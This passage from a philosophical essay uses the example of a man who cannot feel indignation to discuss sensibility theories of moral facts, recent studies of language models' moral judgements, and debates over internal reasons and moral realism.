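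All these people also grew up among others who had the response they lacked. The blind adults had spent their lives talking to sighted people, and the psychopaths had parents and teachers who told them that it was wrong to hit. So the studies show how much someone can learn from people who have the response, but not what someone could learn if nobody had it. Brynjarsdóttir allows that people without nausea can borrow the concept "nauseating" from others, but adds that the concept would not exist if nobody had ever felt nauseous. In the same way, if nobody had ever felt anything like indignation, Carl would have had no one to teach him the word "cruel".

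## What machines trained on human judgements pick up

Carl learned which jokes are cruel from Ruth, who could feel what he could not. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also learns from people who have the sensibility, but from far more of them. Engineers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Nobody gives it a definition of cruelty, but if somebody describes the dinner and asks about the joke, it will very probably answer that the joke was cruel and mention the stammer.

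The text used to train language models contains much more than verdicts. It includes novels in which a character regrets a remark, letters to advice columns, apologies, and long quarrels about whether somebody went too far. Ruth corrected Carl for a year, and a language model learns from the written traces of millions of similar conversations.

An alien that had never met the human sensibility would have none of this. It might be able to measure everything about the dinner, but without the word "cruel" or any word like it, it would have to think on its own of grouping this joke with a forgotten party invitation. McDowell's argument about outsiders concerned someone in roughly this position, who has only neutral descriptions. But people seldom write neutral descriptions, and anyone who reports that the man "mocked" his colleague has already done most of the grouping.

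A language model's success would therefore show that our writing preserves the pattern in our verdicts, and that a learner can extract it without a human childhood, as the argument from finite learning gave some reason to expect. This success would not show that anyone could find the pattern without human judgements to learn from. If the model feels nothing, its success would also count against the idea that only people who feel indignation can tell cruel acts from others, but nobody has proved that it feels nothing.

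### Smells, colours and verdicts

Writing preserves some concepts better than others. In 2025 Qihui Xu, Ping Li and colleagues compared language models' ratings of several thousand English words with people's ratings. The models agreed well with people about features such as how pleasant a thing is, less well about how people perceive it through the senses, and least well about which parts of the body people use with it. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features. This pattern resembles the result for blind adults, who disagreed most with sighted people about colour.

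Writing should preserve moral concepts better than it preserves smells, because people constantly write to argue that somebody behaved badly, and give reasons, but rarely write to defend a claim about how something smells. The pleasantness ratings support this, since people often write about whether they like things.

Early evidence about moral verdicts was encouraging. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between people's average moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the ratings differ greatly. If a model rated every act two points worse than people did, the correlation would still be 1. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites later work by Grizzard and colleagues, who found that models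 agreed only weakly with people on measures other than correlation.

Other researchers found that models could reach the usual verdict for poor reasons. Albrecht and colleagues (2022) showed that language models could outscore people on a set of ethical test questions while making mistakes that people rarely make. They could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a question without changing its moral content. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that putting short, unrelated emotional stories before a case shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the case had little ambiguity. People are also harsher or kinder depending on their mood, so irrelevant influences don't by themselves show that a judge has no moral concepts. But they can make someone a poor judge, just as a person would be a poor judge of jokes if his verdict depended on what he had just read.

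*Position* (2026) helps explain what all these ratings measure by distinguishing whether a model reflects people's broad values, such as caring about harm or loyalty, from whether it applies moral norms correctly in particular cases. Researchers have mostly studied the first by comparing models' answers with questionnaires and large surveys. A model could reflect people's belief that cruelty is bad and still, like Carl with his early rules, wrongly call the goalkeeper cruel.

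### Noticing which features matter

McDowell describes a kind person who notices that a friend at a party is in trouble when others there don't. Most tests of moral judgement don't require this kind of noticing. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that people who write test cases leave out the irrelevant details of real life and describe the rest in words like "steal" and "lie". The test-taker can therefore assume that every remaining detail matters.

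Two experiments tested how much difference this makes. In each, six language models and a group of ordinary people read twelve short stories and answered five questions about them, including which features mattered morally, how much each one mattered, and what else it would help to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each question. In the first experiment, which used stories from published research, four of the six models did better than people at picking out the features that mattered, and no model did significantly worse than people on any question.

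For the second experiment, the researchers used new stories, removed words that might prompt a moral response, and mixed the important features with irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. Three of the models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered, and the other three did about as well, so the models had lost their earlier lead. They still did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

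The differences were modest. The researchers' estimates imply that raters preferred the answers of the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the human ones about 41 per cent of the time. The human answers were not typical, because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each story. The philosophers did no better than other people. This fits the view that people learn to notice such things through upbringing and not through theory, but there were too few philosophers for the result to be strong evidence.

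Kilov and some of the same colleagues later reached a more hopeful conclusion by a different method. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), they used a language model to write 1,000 short moral cases, covering harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in four kinds of social setting. They then made noisy versions of each case, some of which began with an unrelated emotional story from Shaw's experiment. Others contained extra details that made no moral difference, or followed an old chat about something else. Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of the original and noisy versions.

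The researchers compared lists using a program that turns text into a string of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar strings. They scored how similar two strings were, with 1 meaning that the strings point in the same direction. A model's lists for two unrelated cases typically scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Its lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers concluded that it had little effect on what the features were. Under some kinds of noise, a much smaller model's scores fell to the level of unrelated cases, which suggests that the method can detect a failure.

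Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be perfectly stable without detecting anything, by producing the same vague list for every case. Comparing its lists for unrelated cases partly guards against this, because those would match too. But a model could also be stable because it makes the same mistake every time. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models do well on the clean cases.

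Another problem with the clean cases is that the researchers, wanting clear examples, kept only those that scored highly enough on a dictionary of moral words and preferred the ones that scored highest. This is close to the practice the 2025 paper criticized. The later experiment therefore shows that recent models are hard to distract from features that the writing has already marked as moral. It gives less evidence about whether they would notice something wrong in a report that said only that a man imitated the way his colleague talks, and that the colleague looked at his plate and went home early.

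The two results about emotional stories are also compatible, because Shaw and colleagues measured judgements and the later experiment measured lists of features. A model might list the colleague's stammer and his embarrassment every time and still judge the joke more or less harshly after reading about somebody's holiday, as people do when they are in a good mood.

### Checklists and essays

Zhu and Lazar defend language models against another discouraging result. Chiu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, and professional philosophers wrote a checklist for each dilemma, listing what a good analysis should contain. When models analysed the dilemmas in writing, the better models covered roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar think this comparison is unfair, because nobody tries to put every relevant consideration into one essay. They asked models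 to write checklists too, and used an automated judge to count how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them. The table gives the scores on a sample of 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's checklist (%) | Score for the model's essay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
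| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four models are tiny by current standards, but their checklists did almost as well as the large models'. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. It could also mean that the task is easy. Moral dilemmas fall into familiar types, so someone who wrote "considers the effects on everyone involved" and "respects people's right to decide for themselves" on every checklist would often be right.

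The essays separate the large models from the small ones much better than the checklists do. To write a good essay about a dilemma, a model has to choose which of many possible considerations matter in that case. That is closer to what Ruth did at dinner. She could probably have listed many ways a joke can go wrong, and so could Carl after his year of corrections, but the difficulty was in seeing which of them applied to this joke. Zhu and Lazar agree that the tasks differ, and they think checklists show what a model knows while essays show how well it can organise that knowledge.

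About 44 per cent of the items on the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's rule that items should be general enough to apply to different good answers. Rewriting these items raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Such a large change from editing the marking scheme suggests caution about all scores of this kind, including the high ones.

### Imitation and competence

Haas and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, ask in *Nature* what any of these results would prove. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains their worry about what they call the facsimile problem, that a model might imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. They also think moral judgement is hard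 to test because it depends on many considerations at once, including some that are not moral.

Kilov and colleagues compare the problem with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would not be good at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. But we can detect those mistakes only because we can do the division without asking people. If McDowell is right, we cannot check whether a joke is cruel without relying on somebody's sense of cruelty. So a test of moral competence has to take some people's judgement as its standard, and choosing those people is a moral choice.

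A different worry is that the word "competence" may not suit a language model at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if moral competence belongs only to agents who can be motivated, take responsibility and care about others, then current models don't have it, however acceptable their answers are. This is partly a matter of definition. Of the four things an outsider might lack, the experiments test sorting and, to some extent, understanding, because models have to identify which features matter and explain why. They don't test acquaintance with cruelty or being moved by it.

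Researchers can search a model's network for patterns of activity that go with particular concepts, but finding one for indignation would not show that the model feels indignant. Suppose a pattern appeared whenever a text described an injustice, and the model gave milder verdicts when researchers suppressed it. This would be good evidence that the model represents indignation and uses the representation in reaching its verdicts. In the same way, a novelist can represent a murderer's rage, and the representation can affect what she writes, though she may be calm herself.

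Such a pattern might still matter to a sensibility theorist. One account that Deonna and Teroni describe treats an emotion as mostly a way of attending and preparing to act. On that account, a pattern that directed the model's attention to the person being humiliated and changed what the model did next would have some of the features of indignation. If an emotion is more like a sensation, the pattern would have none of the features that matter.

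### Can a machine make moral judgements without feeling?

Some philosophers think the experiments could never show that a machine makes moral judgements. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015, reported in Semler 2025, *Moral Agency without Consciousness*) argue that a robot could never reproduce human moral judgement, because programmers would have to give it the rules of moral deliberation, and morality can't be written down as a set of rules. They also suggest that moral judgement may need conscious experience.

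This argument applies to a machine that follows rules its programmers wrote, but a language model has no such rules about cruelty. The trained network could itself be called an enormous rule, since it settles what the model will answer to every question, but in that sense a human brain may follow an enormous rule too, and nobody concludes that Ruth can't make moral judgements. If uncodifiability means only that people can't state a usable rule, it doesn't prevent a machine from learning to judge as people do. If it means that no physical system could produce the right verdicts, it rules out people as well. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore need their other suggestion, about experience.

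Carissa Véliz defends a stronger form of that suggestion in *Moral zombies* (2021). Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically just like a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz calls algorithms functional moral zombies because they help and harm people through their decisions but feel nothing about it. She thinks that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like. For a machine that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numbers to show their importance.

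Véliz gives the example of someone who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie moves its foot, it is not clear that it has responded to her reason, since it does not know what pain is. Similarly, a robot that carries somebody's heavy shopping is following an instruction, and the strain on the person's arms is not a reason for the robot.

She also argues that programmers can give a machine only stand-ins for moral reasons, and that these sort cases badly. A machine told not to make people cry, because crying usually goes with suffering, would refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but new cases would keep turning up. Carl had the same problem with his rules for "cruel". This was a fair objection to many systems in use when she wrote, but it is weaker against language models, which can usually tell a vaccination from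 an assault even though nobody has given them that exception.

Véliz also says that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. But if someone tells a language model that the colleague had asked for the impression, the model will often change its verdict without being reprogrammed. She could answer that the new information is only more input. The difference between input and a reason would then depend on whether the listener cares, which for Véliz requires feeling. So her argument depends on her claim about feeling, because the examples of inflexible machines no longer support her conclusion.

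Jen Semler argues that a machine with no experiences could still be a moral agent. Moral agency seems to require acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality, and she argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. She thinks that having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can have the concept of sandpaper, though knowing that it is rough may be part of having that concept.

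Of Semler's opponents, Raffaele Rodogno is the most relevant to sensibility theory. He holds that nobody can use "morally wrong" properly without mastering when certain emotions are called for. Rodogno imagines a blind person with a device that tells her what light every object reflects. She could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but not those that link colours with moods, because the links depend on how colours look. Semler replies that this is too strict, since she can learn that blue calms people, and even why, although it doesn't calm her. The colour-blind men who matched colours with emotions much as other men did provide limited evidence for Semler's view.

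Semler's reply answers Rodogno on sorting, but it is less clear that it answers a sensibility theorist on understanding. If "cruel" means meriting indignation, a person who cannot feel indignation, like a blind person who has learned colour words, would know which acts people call cruel, which features they mention and how indignant people behave. She could still ask what these acts are supposed to merit. Anyone who thinks that a person who has never been amused has an incomplete grasp of "funny" should say the same about her grasp of "cruel". Semler would accept that her grasp is incomplete, but would say that nobody has a complete grasp of any concept and that moral agency doesn't require what the machine lacks.

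Semler and Véliz disagree most directly about how much experience moral understanding requires. Semler points out that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they can't imagine being one, and that being sad doesn't give anyone an understanding of depression. Véliz thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is a necessary starting point, though nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain. The octopus example doesn't refute this, since everyone who is moved by it has been in pain. Semler agrees that nobody has met a being with moral understanding and no consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks Véliz needs to explain what experience adds to knowing that pain is bad and that other creatures try to avoid it.

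Véliz's best answer would be that feeling adds concern. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs don't move anyone without feelings. Semler says that a desire doesn't have to feel like anything, so a machine could want other people to do well without any warmth towards them. Such a machine might reliably help people and know a great deal about why they need help. Whether it understands kindness depends on the dispute between Hills and Callahan about moral understanding, which experiments on machines seem unlikely to settle.

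Véliz also has a practical reason for her conclusion. If people come to treat algorithms as moral agents, they may blame the algorithm when things go wrong and excuse its makers. This is a good reason to hold the makers responsible, but it doesn't bear on whether a machine can tell a cruel joke from a harmless one.

### Sorting as people do, and correcting them

A model that sorted every case as people do would share their mistakes, like an outsider who learned the word "cruel" in a slave-owning society. It would still score very well on any test that compared its answers with people's answers. If people today are badly wrong about something, most of the writing that models learn from and the people who rate the models' answers are probably wrong about it too.

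Zhu and Lazar compared the checklists on 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers. Across eleven models, they counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. Some of the models' extra points may be padding, and another language model helped to do the counting. But if a philosopher read the list and agreed that she should have thought of one of these points, the model would have corrected her.

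A model could also help people be consistent. Suppose Ruth used one to keep a diary, and after she condemned the impression of the stammer, it reminded her that she had laughed at an impression of somebody's lisp a month before. Blackburn thinks this kind of inconsistency ought to trouble her. The model would not need to feel anything to detect it, and it could compare far more of her verdicts than she could remember.

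A machine might even do better than people because it lacks some of our feelings. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's suggestion that unmanned weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers, because fear and frustration would not cloud their decisions. This is easy to accept for danger, since a machine with the accident statistics can correct people's fears. But to correct people's indignation, a machine would have to know which indignation was out of place, and people learn that sort of thing by having a sensibility or by relying on someone else's.

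In the checklist and diary cases, people can recognise the correction once somebody points it out. This fits McDowell's picture, in which people improve their moral views by using some of them to criticise others, and it doesn't matter much whether the prompt comes from a friend, a novel or a machine. The case would be different if a model kept classifying something as cruel and people still disagreed after thinking carefully about all the reasons it gave. Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters could settle a dispute like this by laying the heap out in rows. Ruth has no similar test, so she couldn't tell whether the model had detected cruelty she had missed or had gone wrong, as Wittgenstein's pupil did after 1000.

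Researchers could train a model only on writing from a time and place where most people accepted slavery, and then ask it about flogging. If it condemned the practice, it would have picked up more than the average verdict. But some people wrote against slavery at the time, and it would be hard to tell whether the model was only repeating them or had worked out for itself that they had the better arguments. The researchers would also be grading the answers by their own view of slavery. That view seems reasonable to rely on, but it is a moral judgement that they could not replace with a measurement.

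## Whether the facts give reasons to those who cannot see them

Carl is deciding whether to do an impression of his colleague's stammer in his speech at the office party. After his year with Ruth, he knows that it would be cruel and could explain why. He also knows that most people would laugh, which he would enjoy. He doesn't care about the colleague's feelings, and nobody will hold the joke against him afterwards. Ruth has a reason to talk him out of it, but it is less clear whether Carl has any reason not to do the impression.

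If people who cannot see moral facts have no reason to act on them, cruelty could be real and still matter only to people who already cared about it. Birondo (2006), in *Moral Realism without Values*, thinks that twentieth-century philosophers often neglected the question of reasons when they argued about the nature of moral value. He says that a value's status is a matter for metaphysics, not ethics, unless the value is connected with what somebody has reason to do.

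### Williams and Owen Wingrave

Reasons and motives usually go together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), Max and Caroline are deciding whether to eat at a certain restaurant. She mentions its enormous onion rings, he mentions the parking, and each feels some pull both ways. Carl, by contrast, feels no pull when Ruth mentions the colleague.

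Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false if the person has no motive that the action would serve. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams's example comes from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family could know that nothing he cares about would ever lead him to join, and still say that there was a reason for him to enlist.

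Williams doubts that external claims are ever true, but he doesn't think people have reason to do only what they feel like doing. He counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction among a person's motives, and he allows many ways of reasoning from them. A man who wants an entertaining evening can work out what would make it entertaining. Someone who imagines a plan more vividly may lose his desire for it or acquire a new desire. So a person can have a reason he doesn't know about, and he can be wrong about the reasons he thinks he has, like the man who mistakes petrol for gin.

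Carl may well have an internal reason to leave the impression out. He might picture the colleague's face and no longer want to do it. Williams says that when a man refuses medicine he needs and denies any interest in his health, we may still tell him that he has a reason to take it, because we think that at some level he must want to be well. The difficult case is one in which Ruth is sure that Carl has no such motive, and Williams warns that people are seldom in a position to be sure.

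His argument against external reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason, so that the reason explains what he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain his enlisting. The family's reason is supposed to exist even while he has no motivation, so it can't explain anything by itself. Owen would have to come to believe in it.
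3. If he did come to believe that the family tradition was a reason, he would have a new motivation, and with it an internal reason.
4. The defender of external reasons must therefore explain how Owen could come to believe it. A stirring speech that carried him away would not do, because he has to acquire the motivation by considering the matter correctly. Williams takes this to mean that he would have to reach it by deliberating correctly.
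5. Deliberation starts from the motives a person already has. If it could take Owen from his present motives to the army, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, Williams sees no way for the external claim to be true.

Someone might reply that rational people want to do whatever they have reason to do, so Owen only needs to learn that he has a reason. Williams answers that this postpones the problem, because it doesn't explain what Owen would be learning.

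Philosophers disagree about what the argument is and how good it is. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* lists weaknesses in four versions of the standard reading and proposes a different reading. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines newer arguments for the same conclusion, including one based on how people reason with each other, and finds none sufficient.

On Williams's view, Ruth can tell Carl that he is cruel or selfish, and that things would be a lot nicer if he weren't. But Williams calls it "bluff" if she also insists that Carl has a reason to stop while admitting that this reason connects with nothing he cares about. He thinks she would be accusing Carl of irrationality, which isn't usually the trouble with selfish people.

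T. M. Scanlon has answered that a person can fail to respond to a reason without being irrational. If so, Ruth can say that Carl has a reason and accuse him only of missing it. Calling the impression cruel also condemns it, so if Ruth then agrees that Carl has no reason not to do it, she seems to be taking back part of what she said.

### Coming to see a reason

McDowell replies to Williams in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995). He praises Williams's account of the motives and reasoning that a person can draw on as subtle and flexible. He agrees that ethical considerations can leave people cold, and that there may be no argument that would lead such a person from his present motives to better ones. But he rejects the fourth step, because he thinks people can come to consider a matter correctly without being led there by argument. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral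 Reasons*, quotes his remark that it might take "something like a conversion". McDowell describes the change as "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly".

Axel Honneth, whom Cadilha also quotes, compares this with learning to enjoy twelve-tone music. Argument is unlikely to make anyone enjoy it, but someone who goes to enough concerts with a friend who points things out may come to enjoy the music and decide that it was worth hearing even when it bored him. Similarly, Carl might come to care about his colleague after working closely with him, or after being humiliated himself, and decide that he had always had a reason to leave the impression out. This would satisfy Williams's first step, because the converted Carl could leave it out for that reason.

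Honneth meant the comparison as an objection, because it gives rational argument so small a role. Cadilha adds that seeing moral reasons then depends on the luck of a good upbringing, and that we can't call people irrational for missing them. McDowell could accept both points. Luck affects who sees a reason, but that doesn't mean it affects whether the reason exists.

It is harder for McDowell to say which conversions count. Owen's family could say that he needs a conversion too, and that once he felt the honour of the regiment he would see that he had always had a reason to enlist. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* treats conversion as a change in how somebody thinks about a situation, and suggests that whether it can be justified depends partly on the mechanism behind it. This helps to rule out conversions by cults, which use exhaustion and isolation, but Owen might change his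 mind in a respectable way, by reading his grandfather's letters. McDowell would have to rely on his own ethical outlook to say that family honour is not a good enough reason to become a soldier. He thinks that nobody can do better, because "we have only our own lights to go on".

Conversion also has to be possible. Carl grew up among people who minded about cruelty, and he probably has some feelings that a friend could work on. An intelligent being with nothing like sympathy or shame might be beyond conversion. If so, it could never act for the reason we said it had. McDowell could reply that the reason exists anyway. But conversion was supposed to explain how an unmoved person could come to act for such a reason, and it could not do that for this being. It is then hard to see how "it has a reason to stop" differs from "we have a reason to want it to stop".

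### Silenced considerations

McDowell would also object to describing Carl as someone who sees what Ruth sees and doesn't care. "Virtue and Reason" identifies virtue with the sensitivity McDowell finds in kind people, and counts it as knowledge. A kind person needs no extra incentive, such as a good reputation, because anyone who needed one wouldn't be acting out of kindness. So what she sees must fully explain what she does. If Carl saw exactly what Ruth sees and still did the impression, her seeing it couldn't fully explain why she refrains. Something else, presumably a desire, would have to be part of the explanation. McDowell therefore has to deny that Carl sees exactly what Ruth sees.

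McDowell has to describe the difference, or this would be a bare assertion. He begins with Aristotle's suggestion that a person who acts badly may in a way see what is required, but a desire to do something else clouds his view of it. McDowell also explains Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control by saying that some considerations are "silenced".

Suppose two guests at the party think of the impression and keep it to themselves. One judges that it would get a big laugh but hurt the colleague, and that the hurt matters more. She decides correctly but feels that she has given something up. The other guest, who is kind, also knows that people would laugh, but in this situation she doesn't see that as any reason to do the impression. McDowell would say that for her the hurt silences the laugh rather than outweighing it. In his own example, a brave person who has to stay at his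 post cares about staying alive but doesn't see the danger, here and now, as a reason to leave.

If this is part of what the kind guest sees, nobody who finds the laugh tempting can share her view of the situation. Carl finds it tempting, so he doesn't share it. McDowell agrees that people often judge one action better and do another without any clouding. He thinks these people weigh reasons, which is not how virtuous people arrive at their view.

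Cadilha thinks real people are not like this. Someone who finds a wallet may keep it even though she knows she should return it, whereas on McDowell's account she doesn't quite know. The account also seems to give virtuous people a different kind of mind, in which seeing what to do and wanting to do it are a single state. In everyone else they are separate states, and a person can have one without the other. McDowell admits that his virtuous person is an idealisation, and that even the best people we usually meet are partly just self-controlled. But then most of what we ordinarily call moral knowledge falls short of his standard, which hardly anyone meets.

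Silencing also seems wrong for some admirable people. A woman who misses her sister's wedding to sit with a dying friend may have no doubts about her choice and still be sorry, because the wedding was worth going to. McDowell could say that she regrets missing the wedding without thinking she had any reason to go that day. That is possible, but it is then hard to tell a silenced reason from one that is heavily outweighed.

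Even if Carl never misapplies the word "cruel", he and Ruth still disagree about the reasons for and against doing the impression. Carl will mention the laugh as a reason, but the colleague's hurt only as something that Ruth cares about. McDowell can therefore say that Carl is ignorant about reasons without saying that he is confused about which acts are cruel. Charles Larmore, whom Birondo discusses, thinks that people can see that an action is cruel, but that it makes no sense to say that they see that it ought not to be done. He intended this as a criticism of McDowell's comparison with perception, but it also describes how an outsider could be right about which acts are cruel and miss that they ought not to be done.

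Carl would be more puzzling if he also got the reasons right. Suppose he said, apparently sincerely, that the colleague's hurt was a conclusive reason not to do the impression and that the laugh counted for nothing, but then did it anyway, without being tempted or distracted. As with the psychopaths, Hume would take him at his word and McDowell wouldn't, and no further answers from Carl could settle which of them was right.

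McDowell may seem to make his view true by definition, since he won't count anything as full moral knowledge unless it moves the person who has it. He replies that his opponents also make an assumption, that a view of the facts can never move anyone without a separate desire. On his view, we can say that the kind guest wants to spare the colleague, but only because what she saw already explains her restraint. This seems right about many ordinary acts of kindness. But it doesn't show that no being could know the moral facts without caring about them, and a being quite unlike us may be the most likely to do so.

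### The rational wolf

Ruth might try to give Carl a reason by appealing to the fact that he is human. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot argued that we judge people good or defective as members of their species, much as we judge an oak by its roots. Woodcock (2018) explains in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* that such judgements, like Setiya's claims about human nature, don't depend on averages. A wolf ought to hunt with its pack, whatever particular wolves do. On this view too, Carl's indifference is a defect in him as a human being.

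McDowell's "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) appeared before Foot's book but criticises the same basic position. In a story that Cadilha retells, McDowell asks what would happen if a wolf acquired reason. An ordinary wolf hunts with the others, but the rational wolf can think about alternatives, such as lying low during the hunt and turning up for the meal. He can agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why he should join in.

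Lord Shaftesbury thought that even the kindest dog couldn't be virtuous, because it couldn't reflect on its own affections. McDowell's wolf can reflect on his, so the wolf can doubt whether a wolf's affections are any guide to what he should do.

McDowell thinks that once a creature can reason, nature loses its authority over what the creature should do, and a good upbringing can supply a different authority. Through upbringing, people acquire what he calls a second nature, the habits of thought and feeling that let them see reasons. The wolf might acquire one too and come to see that the others were relying on him, so McDowell doesn't conclude that the wolf has no reason to hunt.

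The story weakens any argument that facts about human nature bind non-human reasoners. If "wolves need to" doesn't settle the matter for a thinking wolf, "human beings mind about humiliation" doesn't settle it for Carl, and it is even less likely to settle it for a being that isn't human. But the story also weakens one excuse the outsider might offer. A rational wolf who said that cruelty was no concern of his because he was a wolf would also be treating his nature as decisive. If he grew up among people, he might learn to see the reasons they see. If other rational wolves brought him up, he would acquire their second nature instead, and nothing in the story implies that it would agree with ours.

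This makes moral outlooks look rather like the rules of different games. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, thinks that McDowell needs something like Foot's naturalism to secure his realism. McDowell holds that we correct our ethical outlook only from within, but people correct the rules of games that way too. In Hendley's example, Larry Fitzgerald ran most of the length of the field out of bounds during a Super Bowl to catch and tackle an opponent, which the rules allowed. Fans of the other team complained about the rule. They could have good arguments for changing it even if no fact apart from the game determined what the rule must be. If Foot is right that human beings need justice and kindness to live well, moral practices are not optional in the way that football is.

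Relying on Foot's theory makes it harder to say anything about non-human reasoners. Woodcock points out that standards drawn from human life can't apply directly to Martians or elves. He finds this odd, because it seems a theory of practical reason should cover honesty or justice for beings who reason much as we do.

The theory has trouble with some human beings too. Woodcock asks about the first of our ancestors who had an unusually great capacity for sympathy. She was defective by the standard of what was characteristic of the species at the time. Foot's defenders can reply that we don't simply read the standards off nature, but revise our description of a form of life as we interpret it. But that description then includes some of our views about which traits are good, so it can't provide an independent check on them.

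Carl could also claim to be an exception. Hendley considers people whose genes allow them to smoke and still live long, healthy lives, and says we would exempt them from the general advice not to smoke. Carl might say that most people need sympathy to live well, but that he gets on well without it. The cases differ because the smokers' exemption is about their own health, while Carl's indifference affects the people around him. Those people have a good reason to object, but this doesn't give Carl a reason to change unless he cares about them.

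### Blaming the outsider

On the dispositional account, Carl can know that the impression is cruel just as he might know that a whistle upsets dogs, and whether this gives him a reason depends on what he wants. So a dispositional theorist can easily agree with Williams. On Lewis's version, Carl may still have a reason, if he would want to care about the colleague after fully imagining the evening. Otherwise kindness is a value for Ruth and not for him. Ruth can be angry and use her anger to stop him, but she can't say that he ignored a reason he had.

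A robust realist will usually say that the wrongness of the act gives everyone a reason, including Carl, the wolf and any Martians. This is the simplest answer, but it faces Mackie's question about how anything could have such authority. The realist doesn't have to say that everyone who knows of the reason will be motivated by it, so she can accept that Carl knows of it and doesn't care. She can then easily blame him. She might excuse an outsider who had no way of finding out that the act was wrong, as we excuse a surgeon in 1700 for not washing his hands. Some realists say instead that the act is wrong whether or not Carl has a reason to avoid it.

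A sensibility theorist says the impression merits indignation, but that only tells Carl which feeling would be correct. McDowell connects the feeling with action by saying that anyone who sees the cruelty properly sees a reason not to do it. In a passage Birondo quotes, McDowell finds it implausible that a value could exist independently of human sensibility and still be bound to move the will of anyone who noticed it. His account explains why a kind person is moved, and it allows that Carl has a reason he might come to see. But it doesn't clearly give a reason to a being that could never acquire anything like a human sensibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutcheson thought the moral sense was the source of justifying reasons, though not of the "exciting" reasons that move people to act. On that view, a being with no moral sense would lack justifying reasons.

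In a later essay, "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame", Williams thought that we normally blame people for ignoring a reason they had. When someone had no such reason, blame may still work by helping to create one. If Carl wants Ruth to respect him, her blame gives him a reason to leave the impression out next time. McDowell would describe the same conversation as helping Carl to notice a reason he already had. Ruth would say much the same things to Carl on either view.

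Neither description fits a being that wants nobody's respect and can't be converted, though Ruth could still keep it away from the microphone. On a sensibility theory, an act is cruel only if it merits indignation. If indignation is out of place here because the being had no reason that it could have acted on, the theory seems to imply that its impression wasn't cruel, however much the colleague suffered. A sensibility theorist can avoid this conclusion by separating indignation at what happened from blame of whoever did it. Parents do something similar when a three-year-old copies a visitor's stammer. They are dismayed by what the child did but don't really blame him. But they also expect him to understand it one day, and nobody could expect that of a being that can't be converted.

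## Whether this is realism if rational agents need not converge

A being that no experience could bring round to Ruth's view of the joke might still be excellent at logic and know all of physics. This can seem a good reason to doubt that the joke's cruelty is a fact. The argument behind the doubt is short:

1. There are moral facts.
2. Rational agents with full information and time to reflect will find all the facts.
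3. So rational agents with full information will agree about morality.

Anyone who thinks that fully rational agents could go on disagreeing about morality has to deny either that there are moral facts or that moral facts require such agents to agree. Opponents of realism deny the first claim, and sensibility theorists deny the second. On the sensibility theorists' view, someone can reason perfectly, know everything in a careful report of an event, and still miss its cruelty. Michael Smith held in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that there are moral facts only if fully rational people would end up wanting the same things, and he thought it reasonable to hope that they would.

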